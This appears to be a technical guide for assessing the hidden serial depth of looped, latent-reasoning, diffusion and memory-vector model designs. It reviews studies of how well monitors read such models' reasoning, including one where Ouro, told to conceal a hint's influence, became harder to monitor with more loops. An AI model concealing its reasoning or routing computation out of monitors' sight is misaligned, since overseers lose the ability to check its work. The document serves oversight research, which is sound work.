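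A model can have this problem without any loops. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* also describes two such designs. In the Feedback Transformer, all layers read one shared memory built from the layers at earlier tokens. The Layer-Condensed KV Cache shares the final layer's keys and values with the layers below. In both, early layers can use what late layers computed at earlier tokens. An assessor should therefore check every transformer for sharing between layers.

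### When the longer path carries nothing new

Sharing a cache between loops doesn't necessarily change what a model computes. In some looped models, each loop moves the hidden state closer to a fixed point, where further loops leave it unchanged. Once the state is close to that point, the cache entry from loop 6 is almost the same as the one from loop 10. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* reports that training with random loop counts pushes a model towards such a fixed point, and that the loops can then share a cache without loss.

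*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found that sharing the KV cache across loops doesn't work for every looped model, even when training uses random loop counts. In Parcae 1.3B, for example, sharing moved the state towards a different fixed point, and quality fell. *LoopKV* also reports significantly lower scores on several benchmarks when all loops simply reused the last loop's cache.

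An assessor can use cache sharing as a test. If the model gives the same outputs with a shared cache as with separate ones, a computation limited to *k* loops per token is enough to reproduce what it did, so it wasn't relying on the longer path. The comparison has to cover tasks that need long sequential work. Huginn scored 5.86 out of 10 on a conversation test with four slots and 5.66 with separate caches and 32 loops, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.4. Sharing did no visible harm there, but conversation is a poor test for long hidden calculations.

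Huginn also wasn't trained with a shared cache, so it had not learned to use the route. The variants in *LoopFold* were trained with the same cache policy they later ran with. The test is harder to interpret for a model trained this way, since switching to separate caches may hurt its performance just because it wasn't trained with them.

### What to ask the developer

To compute the depth of a looped model, an assessor needs these facts:

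- The maximum number of loops that the serving system can run. The default isn't enough, since Wang and colleagues doubled Ouro's loops from four to eight without retraining it.
- The rule for stopping early, and what later tokens read in place of the skipped entries. The depth calculation should use the maximum, because a model may take all its loops on the hardest tokens. Published rules may also not apply in practice. The serving software that Wang and colleagues used didn't support Ouro's rule, so every token ran every loop.
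- The cache layout, both for reading prompts and for writing, and whether any stage of training used it.
- The state from which each token's first loop starts. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops on average. This hands a hidden vector from the top of one token to the bottom of the next, so ten loops per token would give a path of 10,000 loops over 1,000 tokens, whatever the cache layout.
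- Whether a stated depth covers one token or the whole run. In the case with five slots, "ten loops" and "5,005 loops" both describe the same model. OpenAI's statement that Astra, which reportedly uses loops, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth doesn't specify which it means.

### Do trained models use their loops?

A model may not use the capacity that its repeated layers provide. In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the model learned early on to ignore the state passed from loop to loop. With 32 loops it had the capacity of a 132-layer network, but it predicted text just as well with one loop.

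The final model from the successful run did use its loops. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, it solved 34.8% with 32 loops and none with one, by the stricter of two scoring methods. But the model could write out its working in this test, so the loops may have improved each written step without replacing any.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden steps directly. They gave Huginn short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately and ran 16 loops. They then used the logit lens and the coda lens to translate the hidden state after each loop into tokens. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's closing layers.

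If Huginn solved such sums in stages, the intermediate result should have risen up the list of likely tokens before the final answer did. Lu and colleagues tracked the ranks of both in 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly and whose results were single digits. Both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. For most sums, the order reversed around the sixth loop, possibly because the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not settle this.

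The two translation methods often disagreed. For the same state after the block's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits. Lu and colleagues therefore don't rule out hidden reasoning that they failed to detect with these methods. The sums are also so short that a model could finish two operations within one or two loops, and a trace taken once per loop might not show them separately.

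They also tested Huginn on GSM8K without written working. Its accuracy rose from 3.11% with four loops to 4.93% with 32, then stayed level up to 256. With written working, it reached 24.87% by strict marking and 38.13% by lenient marking. So Huginn couldn't replace its written reasoning with more loops. This is fairly strong evidence about Huginn, but the model is small by current standards, and no stage of its training rewarded it for solving problems without written working.

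### Are looped models harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops make written reasoning less revealing. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. Another language model, the monitor, then read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed that the model had relied on this information. The score compares how often the monitor detected this reliance with how often the information must have changed the outcome, and its maximum is 100%.

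In the hardest versions, the prompt told the model to hide what had influenced it. The table shows the three tasks on which monitoring of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking got worse when the prompt gave a plain instruction to hide this influence.

| Task | Monitoring score, 4 loops | Monitoring score, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 loops | Correct answers, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% | 49.0% |
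| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4% | 59.3% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed roughly level. Across all tasks, changes in score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or reasoning length. In one logic puzzle, the model referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, but gave the same answer each time.

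One possible explanation is that the model did more of its thinking silently. Others are that extra loops made it better at following the instruction to hide the guess, or that running more loops than its default changed its style. Leaving out a guess takes very little sequential work, so the result is better evidence about concealment than about long hidden calculations. The logic task also had only 50 questions.

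Wang and colleagues then compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always runs its layers twice, with six models without loops. With no instruction to hide, its average score was 81.4%, and the others ranged from 67.2% to 76.9%. Under the plain instruction to conceal, it scored 78.8% and the others 66.2% to 79.3%. Looping didn't make this model unusually hard to monitor. The models also differed in training data and ability, so the comparison can't isolate a small effect of looping.

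In September 2026, Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover reported the less reassuring result that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal ones in one setting. Wang and colleagues group this work with studies that examine looping through post-training, whereas their own study changed only the number of loops in finished models. One setting doesn't settle the matter, but a model may learn to rely on its loops during post-training.

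Reading the hidden state at each loop may not make up for a less revealing chain of thought. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model (2.3 million parameters) on a task whose input sometimes leaked the way to a reward. Simple classifiers that read the hidden state at every loop perfectly separated inputs with the leak from those without it. Classifiers that read only the input did equally well, as did classifiers applied to the model before reinforcement learning. The perfect scores are therefore no evidence that the classifiers detected anything the model did in its loops.

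None of these experiments tested the route through a shared cache. Lu and colleagues traced single forward passes, and the standard Ouro design keeps a separate cache for each loop.

### Is looping only a way to reuse parameters?

The main argument against worrying about loops is that a 120-layer transformer can do anything that 60 layers run twice can do, by using the same weights in both halves. It can also do more, because the halves may differ. On this view, anyone who accepts the 120-layer model should accept the looped one, which simply takes less memory to store. The argument is sound when the number of loops is fixed and each loop has its own cache, and the results for Nanbeige fit it.

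However, a loop count is easier to raise than a layer count. A developer building a transformer with 1,000 separate layers would have to store and train all of them, whereas an operator can get the same depth from Huginn by running it for 249 loops. The main limit is computing time, since every loop takes as much computation as the one before. Pre-training Huginn took about as much computation as pre-training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Extra loops also seem to stop helping quickly at present. In tests by Wang and colleagues, going from four to eight loops left Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's average accuracy almost unchanged. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes Huginn, from 2025, as still the deepest looped transformer in the academic literature.

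The comparison with 120 layers fails if early loops can read cache entries that late loops wrote for earlier tokens. The hidden path can then keep growing from token to token without limit, even with only two loops per token.

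## Check for hidden vectors fed back in place of text

Some designs skip the sampled token and feed the model's final vector back in as the next input. Each of these latent steps adds a whole forward pass to the hidden path. Other designs feed back the vector along with a sampled word or a whole draft, so the output looks like an ordinary model's.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where the final vector from each step becomes the input to the next. After a fixed number of steps, another marker switches the model back to writing.

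If the model takes *n* latent steps, the hidden path is *n* + 1 passes long, because one more pass has to process the last vector. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* rounds this to *n* times the depth of one pass, so 1,000 latent steps would make a model about 1,000 times as deep.

An ordinary model has never received its own final vectors as input, and nobody can supply correct latent steps for it to copy. Hao and colleagues therefore started from written solutions and took the text away in stages:

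1. Train the model on complete written solutions.
2. Replace the first written step with one or two latent steps, and train the model to predict the remaining text.
3. Replace the first two written steps, then the first three, and so on until only the answer is left.

Training scores only the remaining text, so a vector only has to help the model predict what comes next, not encode the sentence it replaced. Gradients also pass back through every vector. The vectors therefore break two of Redwood's conditions, the one on new outputs and the one on gradients.

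Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a chain of linked statements about made-up categories such as "lempus" and "grimpus". The table includes control models trained on the same staged schedule but without latent vectors.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
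| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same schedule, with meaningless pause tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same schedule, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent steps from the start, without the schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues suggested that this was because one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search many routes in parallel. In one puzzle, when they made the model write after one latent step, its top option had a probability of only 0.33. After two latent steps, it gave a probability of 0.87 to an option from a different branch.

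But the pause tokens did almost as well, so most of the gain on ProsQA must come from the training schedule. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be what limits models on that task. GSM8K provides better evidence that the hidden vectors helped. Six latent steps scored 10 points higher there than pause tokens, but 9 points lower than written reasoning.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, later repeated the comparison on a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, Coconut solved 46.6%, compared with 11.3% for direct answers and 80.6% for written reasoning. A model trained to drop its written steps without gaining latent ones solved 24.8%. Two later refinements of Coconut reached 48.3% and 53.6%. Latent steps therefore seem to help with mathematics in larger models too, though they still fell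 far short of written reasoning. Coconut wrote about ten tokens per problem, compared with about 2,000 for written reasoning.

### A hidden vector beside every word

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the text and added a hidden route next to it. Their model samples a token at every step as usual. The software then combines that token's embedding **e**ₜ with the final vector **h**ₜ₋₁ from the previous step, and the result is the next input:

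**u**ₜ = (**W**ᴴ**h**ₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(**W**ᴳ**e**ₜ)

The two **W**s are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden vector thus supplies the content, and the sampled word only controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass.

Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase the total serial depth of generation. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens runs about *T* × *L* layers in sequence either way. In an ordinary transformer, though, a readable token interrupts the sequence after every *L* layers. Here the hidden path can bypass the token each time, so opaque serial depth rises from about *L* layers to about *T* × *L*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method increases unverbalised computation between written steps, and that this makes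 the chain of thought harder to monitor.

Their model has 24 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers. By Redwood's approximate formula, one pass is about 1,800 gates deep. After ten tokens, the hidden path is about 18,000 gates long, which exceeds Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 for open models that reason in text. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 1.8 million gates long.

An assessor therefore can't tell from normal-looking text whether a limit holds. Redwood likewise holds that a model that generates tokens in parallel with a hidden state still has a long path through that state. An assessor has to list everything that enters the bottom of the stack at each step and also check the layers above it. Wang and colleagues name three related designs (T²MLR, the Latent Recurrent Transformer and Recirculation) that send a vector from a late middle layer at one token to an early middle layer at the next.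 In these designs, each token adds the layers between those two points to the path.

### How training teaches the model to use the vector

Computing the feedback exactly requires training on one token at a time, which is slow. Wang and colleagues approximate it with several passes over the whole text, each of which processes all positions in parallel. The first pass has no feedback. In the second, each position also receives the final vector that the first pass computed for the previous position. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second. Training with *k* passes therefore covers only *k* − 1 steps of feedback.

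Most batches need only one pass. The main schedule used one pass for 75% of training, two for 22% and three for 3%, with the extra passes near the end. The model stayed stable through 1,000 feedback passes when training included the three-pass batches, but without them its hidden vectors became unstable once it ran for more steps than it had trained on.

This model is therefore an ordinary transformer for most of its training and gains the recurrence late, as Mozer and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues also suggest that developers could convert existing pre-trained models this way, though they have not tested it.

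The table shows results for a model with about a billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens and then tuned to follow instructions. The first two columns of scores use the same weights, first with the feedback off and then with it on. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

| Task | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary transformer, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary transformer, 1 trillion tokens |
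|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

Turning on the feedback raised scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The comparison with ordinary transformers slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the extra passes increased pre-training compute by half. Still, the method improves results, adds almost nothing to the cost of serving, and saves training data, which some developers are short of. These are strong commercial reasons to try it at a larger scale.

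Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on, as one would expect if the vector were replacing some of the written reasoning. The effect was weaker after tuning on solutions that ordinary models had written out in full. Wang and colleagues suspect that such examples push the model back towards writing everything down, and that training it on its own outputs might keep its reasoning short.

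### Three passes rebuild most of the hidden state

One result suggests that this particular model hardly uses its long hidden path. An operator sometimes has to rebuild the KV cache from saved text. The cache also depends on the hidden vectors, and recomputing those exactly takes one pass per token. Wang and colleagues instead tried a few parallel passes on four MATH-500 solutions averaging 420 tokens.

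Three passes rebuilt the keys with 1.17% error and the values with 1.22% error. With the rebuilt cache, the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Much of the remaining error was rounding, since errors of about 1% remained even when the researchers supplied the true vectors they had recorded during generation.

A path of three passes can carry the vector across only two feedback steps, so anything the model had worked out over a longer hidden chain should have been missing, but almost nothing was. On these problems, the model seems to have relied on its text for long calculations and on the vector for recent context.

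Four solutions from a small model are weak evidence, and the model had never trained on more than three passes. Reinforcement learning over long answers could teach it to use more. But the test is easy to repeat after each stage of training, and if a model starts to need ten or fifty passes, it has begun to do longer computations in its hidden state. The test can't justify lowering the computed depth, because that would require a three-pass circuit to match the model's behaviour on all inputs.

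### Latent stretches between marker tokens

Yang and colleagues designed Switch, a model that controls when it stops writing text. It emits one marker token to enter latent mode, takes at least a few latent steps as in Coconut, and emits another marker to return to text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of sampled tokens, but a latent step has no such probability. Because the markers are tokens, reinforcement learning can adjust their probabilities along with those of the text, while gradients still flow through the latent steps between them.

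Training started with ordinary written solutions. The researchers put markers around stretches where the base model was unsure what came next, then gradually replaced the words inside with latent steps. Replacing words in all the stretches at the same time worked better than doing one stretch at a time, probably because a model that still has most of its text can ignore the latent steps.

On MATH-500, Switch solved 79.3% of problems, far more than any of the Coconut-style models, but it wrote 1,721 tokens per problem while they wrote about ten. Written reasoning is the fairer comparison. It solved 80.6% with 2,079 tokens, so Switch replaced about a sixth of the text and lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the share of problems on which Switch entered latent mode fell from 81% to 58%, even though the reward included a bonus for correct answers that used latent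 mode.

The markers also let Yang and colleagues inspect and alter the hidden state at fixed points. After reinforcement learning, the model gave the opening marker a probability of 0.48 at places where the training data opened a latent stretch, compared with 0.002 at random places, so it had evidently learned where to switch. Interventions on the latent vectors showed that they held information specific to the problem and that the answer depended on it.

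Nearly all of this useful computation happened in a single transition, right after the model entered latent mode. In the main evaluation, the software forced the model to take at least four latent steps, because otherwise it left latent mode after one. Like the full-bandwidth transformer, the trained model used much less hidden depth than its design allows.

To calculate depth, an assessor has to add up all the latent steps in an answer. Written text between two latent stretches doesn't reset the count, since later tokens can still read the cache entries from earlier latent steps. The table applies this to an answer with 1,000 written tokens, assuming the system keeps those entries.

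| Design | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 pass |
| Coconut, six latent steps before the text | 7 passes |
| Switch, ten stretches of four latent steps each | 41 passes |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1,000 passes |

### DiffusionGemma

Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly until it reads as text, rather than writing from left to right. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined one such model from their own company, Google DeepMind. DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, and revises each one up to 48 times.

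In each revision, the model computes probabilities for every position at once. The software samples a token at each position, keeps those where the model's confidence is fairly high, and replaces the rest with random tokens. It passes this draft to the next revision along with a vector for each position, which is a mixture of token embeddings much like those in Soft Thinking. When a canvas is finished, the model adds its tokens to the prompt and starts a new canvas, so the hidden path can't continue from one canvas to the next.

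The computed depth depends almost entirely on whether the assessor counts what passes between revisions as readable. Engels and colleagues used DeepMind's automatic calculator with a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the matching ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 |
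| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These figures aren't comparable to Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 because they come from a different method. The highest figure is for a run with all 48 revisions. The model normally stops after 12 to 16, which would make its usual depth about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3%, and flattening the rest. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. The researchers then had the model answer 800 real user prompts and compared the remaining tokens with the finished text. With the probability cut-off, most of the tokens matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one, so the vectors seem to carry mainly guesses about the wording. With the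 eight most likely tokens, many were hard to interpret, but mostly because the model already gave one word nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

In a separate set of tests, monitors learned about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's, but the order of DiffusionGemma's reasoning was harder to reconstruct. Any word can change at any revision, and later words can influence earlier ones, so the model can settle on part of an answer before the steps that lead to it.

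Redwood still counts DiffusionGemma as deep. Pre-training on human text does nothing to give the vectors a human meaning. Redwood also doubts that tools for reading a model's internals can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects these tools to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that their own result relies on a design that pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of real words, and that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors much more opaque.

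The experiment could also miss hidden content, because the tokens that remain after the cut keep their exact weights. Eight weights per position across 256 positions could hold a lot of information. The results suggest that the current model doesn't depend on information encoded in these weights, but nothing in the design prevents a future version from learning to use them this way. For the released model, 23,571 is therefore a fair estimate of the depth that a careful reader would miss, while 608,016 is the more appropriate figure for deciding whether to train a successor.

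### Diffusion that passes only tokens

Diffusion models don't have to pass hidden vectors between revisions. LLaDA and Dream, two open models, pass only tokens and blanks. Redwood counts every draft as readable because the tokens have the same meanings as in pre-training, so the hidden path is one revision long. Other designs, such as Plaid, revise noisy embeddings instead of words, so their hidden path runs through every revision.

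A low depth helps only if someone reads the drafts. A log that keeps only the finished text of a 48-step answer omits 47 of the 48 drafts a monitor could have read. Redwood also suspects that the drafts will be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought. The model reasons across the whole block at once, half-finished drafts tend to look garbled, and heavy reinforcement learning would probably make this worse. An assessor of a token-only model should ask whether the operator stores the intermediate drafts, and have someone try to answer questions from them.

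### Monitoring models that reason in vectors

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared how well monitors work on written and latent reasoning. They gave models the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had relied on the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to detect whether the model had relied on it.

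The hint was always the correct answer, so a monitor can't just check whether the model's answer matches it. The model might have got the answer right without the hint.

Ferreira and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.2 1B that answered directly, reasoned in text or reasoned in latent steps. The two latent versions were CODI, which learns to match the internal state of a text-reasoning model just before it answers, and SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder that learns to rebuild one written step from each latent step. The latent versions were at first poorly suited to the test, because a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all the models to exploit hints. After that training, CODI scored 54.4% without a hint and 94.5% with one, while the model that reasoned in text scored 59.5% and 98.6%.

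A small classifier applied to the model's activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor, whether the model had reasoned in text or in vectors. On mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning could match it, because the working often led to a different number from the answer the model gave. The text was less revealing on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent.

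This is encouraging for operators who know what misbehaviour to look for and have labelled examples of it, because they may be able to detect it without a chain of thought. But the classifier learned from such examples and can detect only whether the model relied on a hint, not a plan that nobody thought to look for. Like the tests on Ouro, this test also doesn't cover long hidden reasoning.

### Turning latent steps back into words

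The simplest way to read a latent step is to check which words the model would have written at that point. Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut and found that the first latent step in a maths problem often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation. But this method, called the logit lens, can be unreliable, as the conflicting translations of Huginn's states showed.

SIM-CoT's decoder is a more ambitious attempt, since training shapes the latent steps so that the decoder can read them. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, before the extra training on hints, SIM-CoT was no less accurate than CODI on mathematics, solving 56.1% of GSM8K compared with 55.5%. It did slightly worse on common-sense questions, with 64.4% compared with 66.4%. When the researchers trained monitors on text recovered from the latent steps, the monitors matched the activation classifier on mathematics but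 not on common-sense questions. On new sets of questions, monitoring held up well for mathematics but got worse for common sense.

The decoder needs a written solution for every latent step it learns to translate. If reinforcement learning later teaches the model steps that no written solution contains, the decoder has no examples of them to learn from, but it may still produce a plausible sentence. Before relying on such a translation, an assessor should put known facts in the problem, change them, and check that the decoded text changes too.

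## Check for memory vectors that outlast a single run

All the hidden paths described so far end when the model finishes its answer, so an assessor can calculate their maximum length from the numbers of layers, loops and tokens. Some systems keep vectors after a run ends, and later runs read and rewrite them, so hidden work can build up across runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers, context length and vector width then no longer limit depth. The number of runs or memory writes still limits it, but they expect that limit to be too high to offer any assurance.

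### One write a day for a year

Suppose an assistant runs on Gemma 3 1B. Each evening, one forward pass reads the day's text and the vectors stored the evening before, and its final layer produces new vectors to replace the stored ones. During the day, the assistant reasons and answers in ordinary text. That text doesn't interrupt the hidden path, because the vectors pass from one evening to the next without going through it.

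A second assistant writes a text summary each evening and starts from it the next day. The table uses Redwood's count of 1,954 gates for one pass.

| Day | Hidden path with stored vectors | Hidden path with text summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,954 | 1,954 |
| 9 | 17,586 | 1,954 |
| 30 | 58,620 | 1,954 |
| 365 | 713,210 | 1,954 |

The first assistant's path passes Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 gates on the ninth day. If the assistant rewrote its memory 100 times a day, the path would be about 71 million gates long after a year.

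Limiting the size of the memory doesn't limit the length of the path. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fixed-capacity memories as repeatedly writing accumulated content into a bounded set of states, and this rewriting lengthens the path. But the figures in the table are only capacities, so a model that copied its vectors forward unchanged every evening would have the same computed depth as one that used them to work on a problem all year.

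### Text notes, text summaries and saved caches

Agents that work for hours fill up their context, so their software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI as popular coding agents that write this summary as text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* reports that some current models also keep text notes for later conversations, and it treats vector memories as something models might form in future. Deployed agents therefore seem to normally store their memory as text, though two sources are weak evidence for a whole industry.

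Text notes and summaries add no hidden depth, because the path ends at the written words. This is still true if an agent searches its notes with a vector database, provided the model receives the notes as text, because the vectors only help choose which notes it reads. An assessor should check what the software loads into the model at the start of a run, since a readable summary may have vectors attached to it.

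A saved KV cache consists of vectors, and an operator may keep one for days to avoid processing a long document again. But the cache adds no depth if one parallel pass over the original text would rebuild it. Redwood says it would be "wholly unreasonable" to assign a model a high depth only because it uses caching.

The same holds for Transformer-XL, a 2019 design that reads a long text in segments and caches states from earlier segments. Each layer reads cached states only from the layer directly below, much as with a KV cache. This remains true if the software deletes the old text, but the operator then needs a log of the text to rebuild the cache.

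But a process that edits the cache can break this equivalence. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a method that updates the KV cache and performs better when the "sleep" lasts longer. One pass over the text would not reproduce the edited cache, so an assessor has to add the update steps to the path.

### Memory vectors passed from segment to segment

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, gave a transformer a small set of vectors to carry from one segment of text to the next. It works like this:

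1. The software places the current memory vectors at both the start and the end of a segment.
2. The segment's tokens can read the vectors at the start. The vectors at the end can read all the tokens.
3. The final layer's output for the vectors at the end becomes the memory for the next segment.

The third step leads from the top of the stack to the bottom, once per segment. The hidden path can therefore pass through every layer in every segment, giving it a length of the number of segments times the number of layers. Transformer-XL stores more vectors because it keeps a set for each layer, but its hidden path is no longer than one pass through the layers.

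In one copying test, researchers split the same 360 tokens into more and more segments. Transformer-XL eventually did no better than a model without memory, while the Recurrent Memory Transformer kept copying perfectly. Copying needs storage but little sequential work, so this result doesn't show that the model used its extra depth. In other copying tests, the model learned to use its memory even though training passed no gradients between segments. Banning such gradients would therefore not be enough to stop a model from using stored vectors.

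A later version, the Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT), gives each layer its own memory, which goes only to the same layer in the next segment. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of steps in the longest path is then only the number of segments plus the number of layers, minus one. A scan like the one used for DeltaNet probably can't shorten this path further, because what a layer writes depends on what it has just read from the old memory.

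The shorter path also makes the model faster, since hardware can process different layers of different segments at the same time. On 131,072 tokens, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with this memory ran 3.3 times as fast as the ordinary model. The original design can't be run in parallel this way, so developers have a commercial reason to choose the shallower one. But the shallower design's path still grows with the text. Sivtsov and colleagues cite results for ARMT on sequences of up to 50 million tokens, which would be about 49,000 segments of 1,024 tokens each.

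Other systems compress a text into vectors only once. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) distinguishes memories that encode each segment independently from those that carry the previous block forward. With independent encoding, the path runs through the encoder, then through the model that reads the vectors, and ends at the next token. An assessor can tell the two apart by checking whether the component that writes new vectors also reads old ones.

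### Vectors attached to a text summary

At each compaction in REMORY, the agent writes a text summary, and a separate network then produces up to 4,096 vectors to place after it. That network reads the agent's recent history, including the vectors from the previous compaction. The vectors can therefore pass information from one compaction to the next without it appearing in any summary, and the logs would still contain a normal summary.

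Xia and colleagues trained the memory network by comparing two copies of the same frozen model. One copy received the full history, and the other received only the summary and the vectors. Training adjusted the memory network until the second copy's predictions resembled the first's. The vectors count as unreadable under Redwood's conditions because they are a new kind of output and gradients flow back through them.

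The vectors improved every reported agent score. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

| Test | Text summary only | Text summary and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 33.4 | 41.0 |

Longer summaries may not be a substitute for memory vectors. On a test of finding insights in long documents and citing their sources, the model scored 39.8 with a summary and 43.4 with the vectors added. Replacing the vectors with extra text of the same length left the score at 39.8. This gives developers an incentive to adopt vector memory, but its effect on running costs is unclear because the published costs leave out the memory network.

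In a simulated trading trial from 20 to 23 September 2026, the agent with vectors compacted its context 45 times. If the vectors survived every restart, one hidden path could have run through all 45 compactions. Each compaction adds to that path the layers of the memory network and of the part of the main model that the network uses.

However, the training target gives little reason to expect long hidden calculations. It rewards the vectors for reproducing what the model would have done with its full history in context, which mostly requires good recall. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with the vectors in place would, by contrast, reward any use of them that helped the agent succeed.

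### Memory modules that change as the model reads

*Titans* (2025) stores information in the weights of a small network inside the model and updates those weights at run time. Surprising input changes the weights more. According to *Decision Titan* (2026), the software splits the input into chunks and passes information from one chunk to the next through this network. Titans also has a component called "persistent memory", but it carries nothing from one run to another, because its contents are fixed after training and don't depend on the input.

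*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) places Titans in a family of methods that train each memory layer on its own task of predicting a value from its key. The gradient for one layer's memory doesn't reach the layers below. The hidden path can therefore go up through the layers and forward through successive updates, but not down to a lower layer.

How many updates follow one another depends on which weights the software uses to compute each gradient:

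| Weights used for the gradient | Sequential updates over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Those left by the previous token | 100,000 |
| Those at the start of the current 1,000-token chunk | 100 |
| Those at the start of the text | None, because the gradients can be added up in parallel |

If the memory is a linear function, the first rule gives DeltaNet, and a scan shortens the path. No such shortcut is known for the deeper networks that Titans uses. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the second rule and derives a formula that computes the memory at the end of a chunk all at once, even when each token has its own learning rate.

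An assessor may need the code to find out which rule applies. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

### Gradient steps during a task

The method that Tandon and colleagues developed, TTT-E2E, trains part of the main network while it works. ("TTT" stands for test-time training.) The model predicts each token as it reads. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, the software measures the prediction error and adjusts the weights:

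*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − *η* × (average gradient over batch *i*, computed with *W*ᵢ₋₁)

*W* stands for the adjustable weights and *η* for the step size. The model processes the next batch with the new weights. When it generates a long answer, the software trains it on its own output in the same way.

Only the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers change. In a 24-layer model, the hidden path goes up to the prediction error, back down through the top six layers as the gradient, into their weights, and up through the same six layers for the next batch. If a backward step through a layer counts about the same as a forward step, each update adds about 12 layers to the path. The weights in the lower 18 layers never change, so a result computed in the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as a written token.

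The next table shows the different kinds of memory in a 24-layer model that has read 128 segments of 1,024 tokens. It counts the layers along the path but not the gates.

| What carries over between segments | Longest hidden path | What ends the path |
|---|---|---|
| Text summary | 24 | The written summary |
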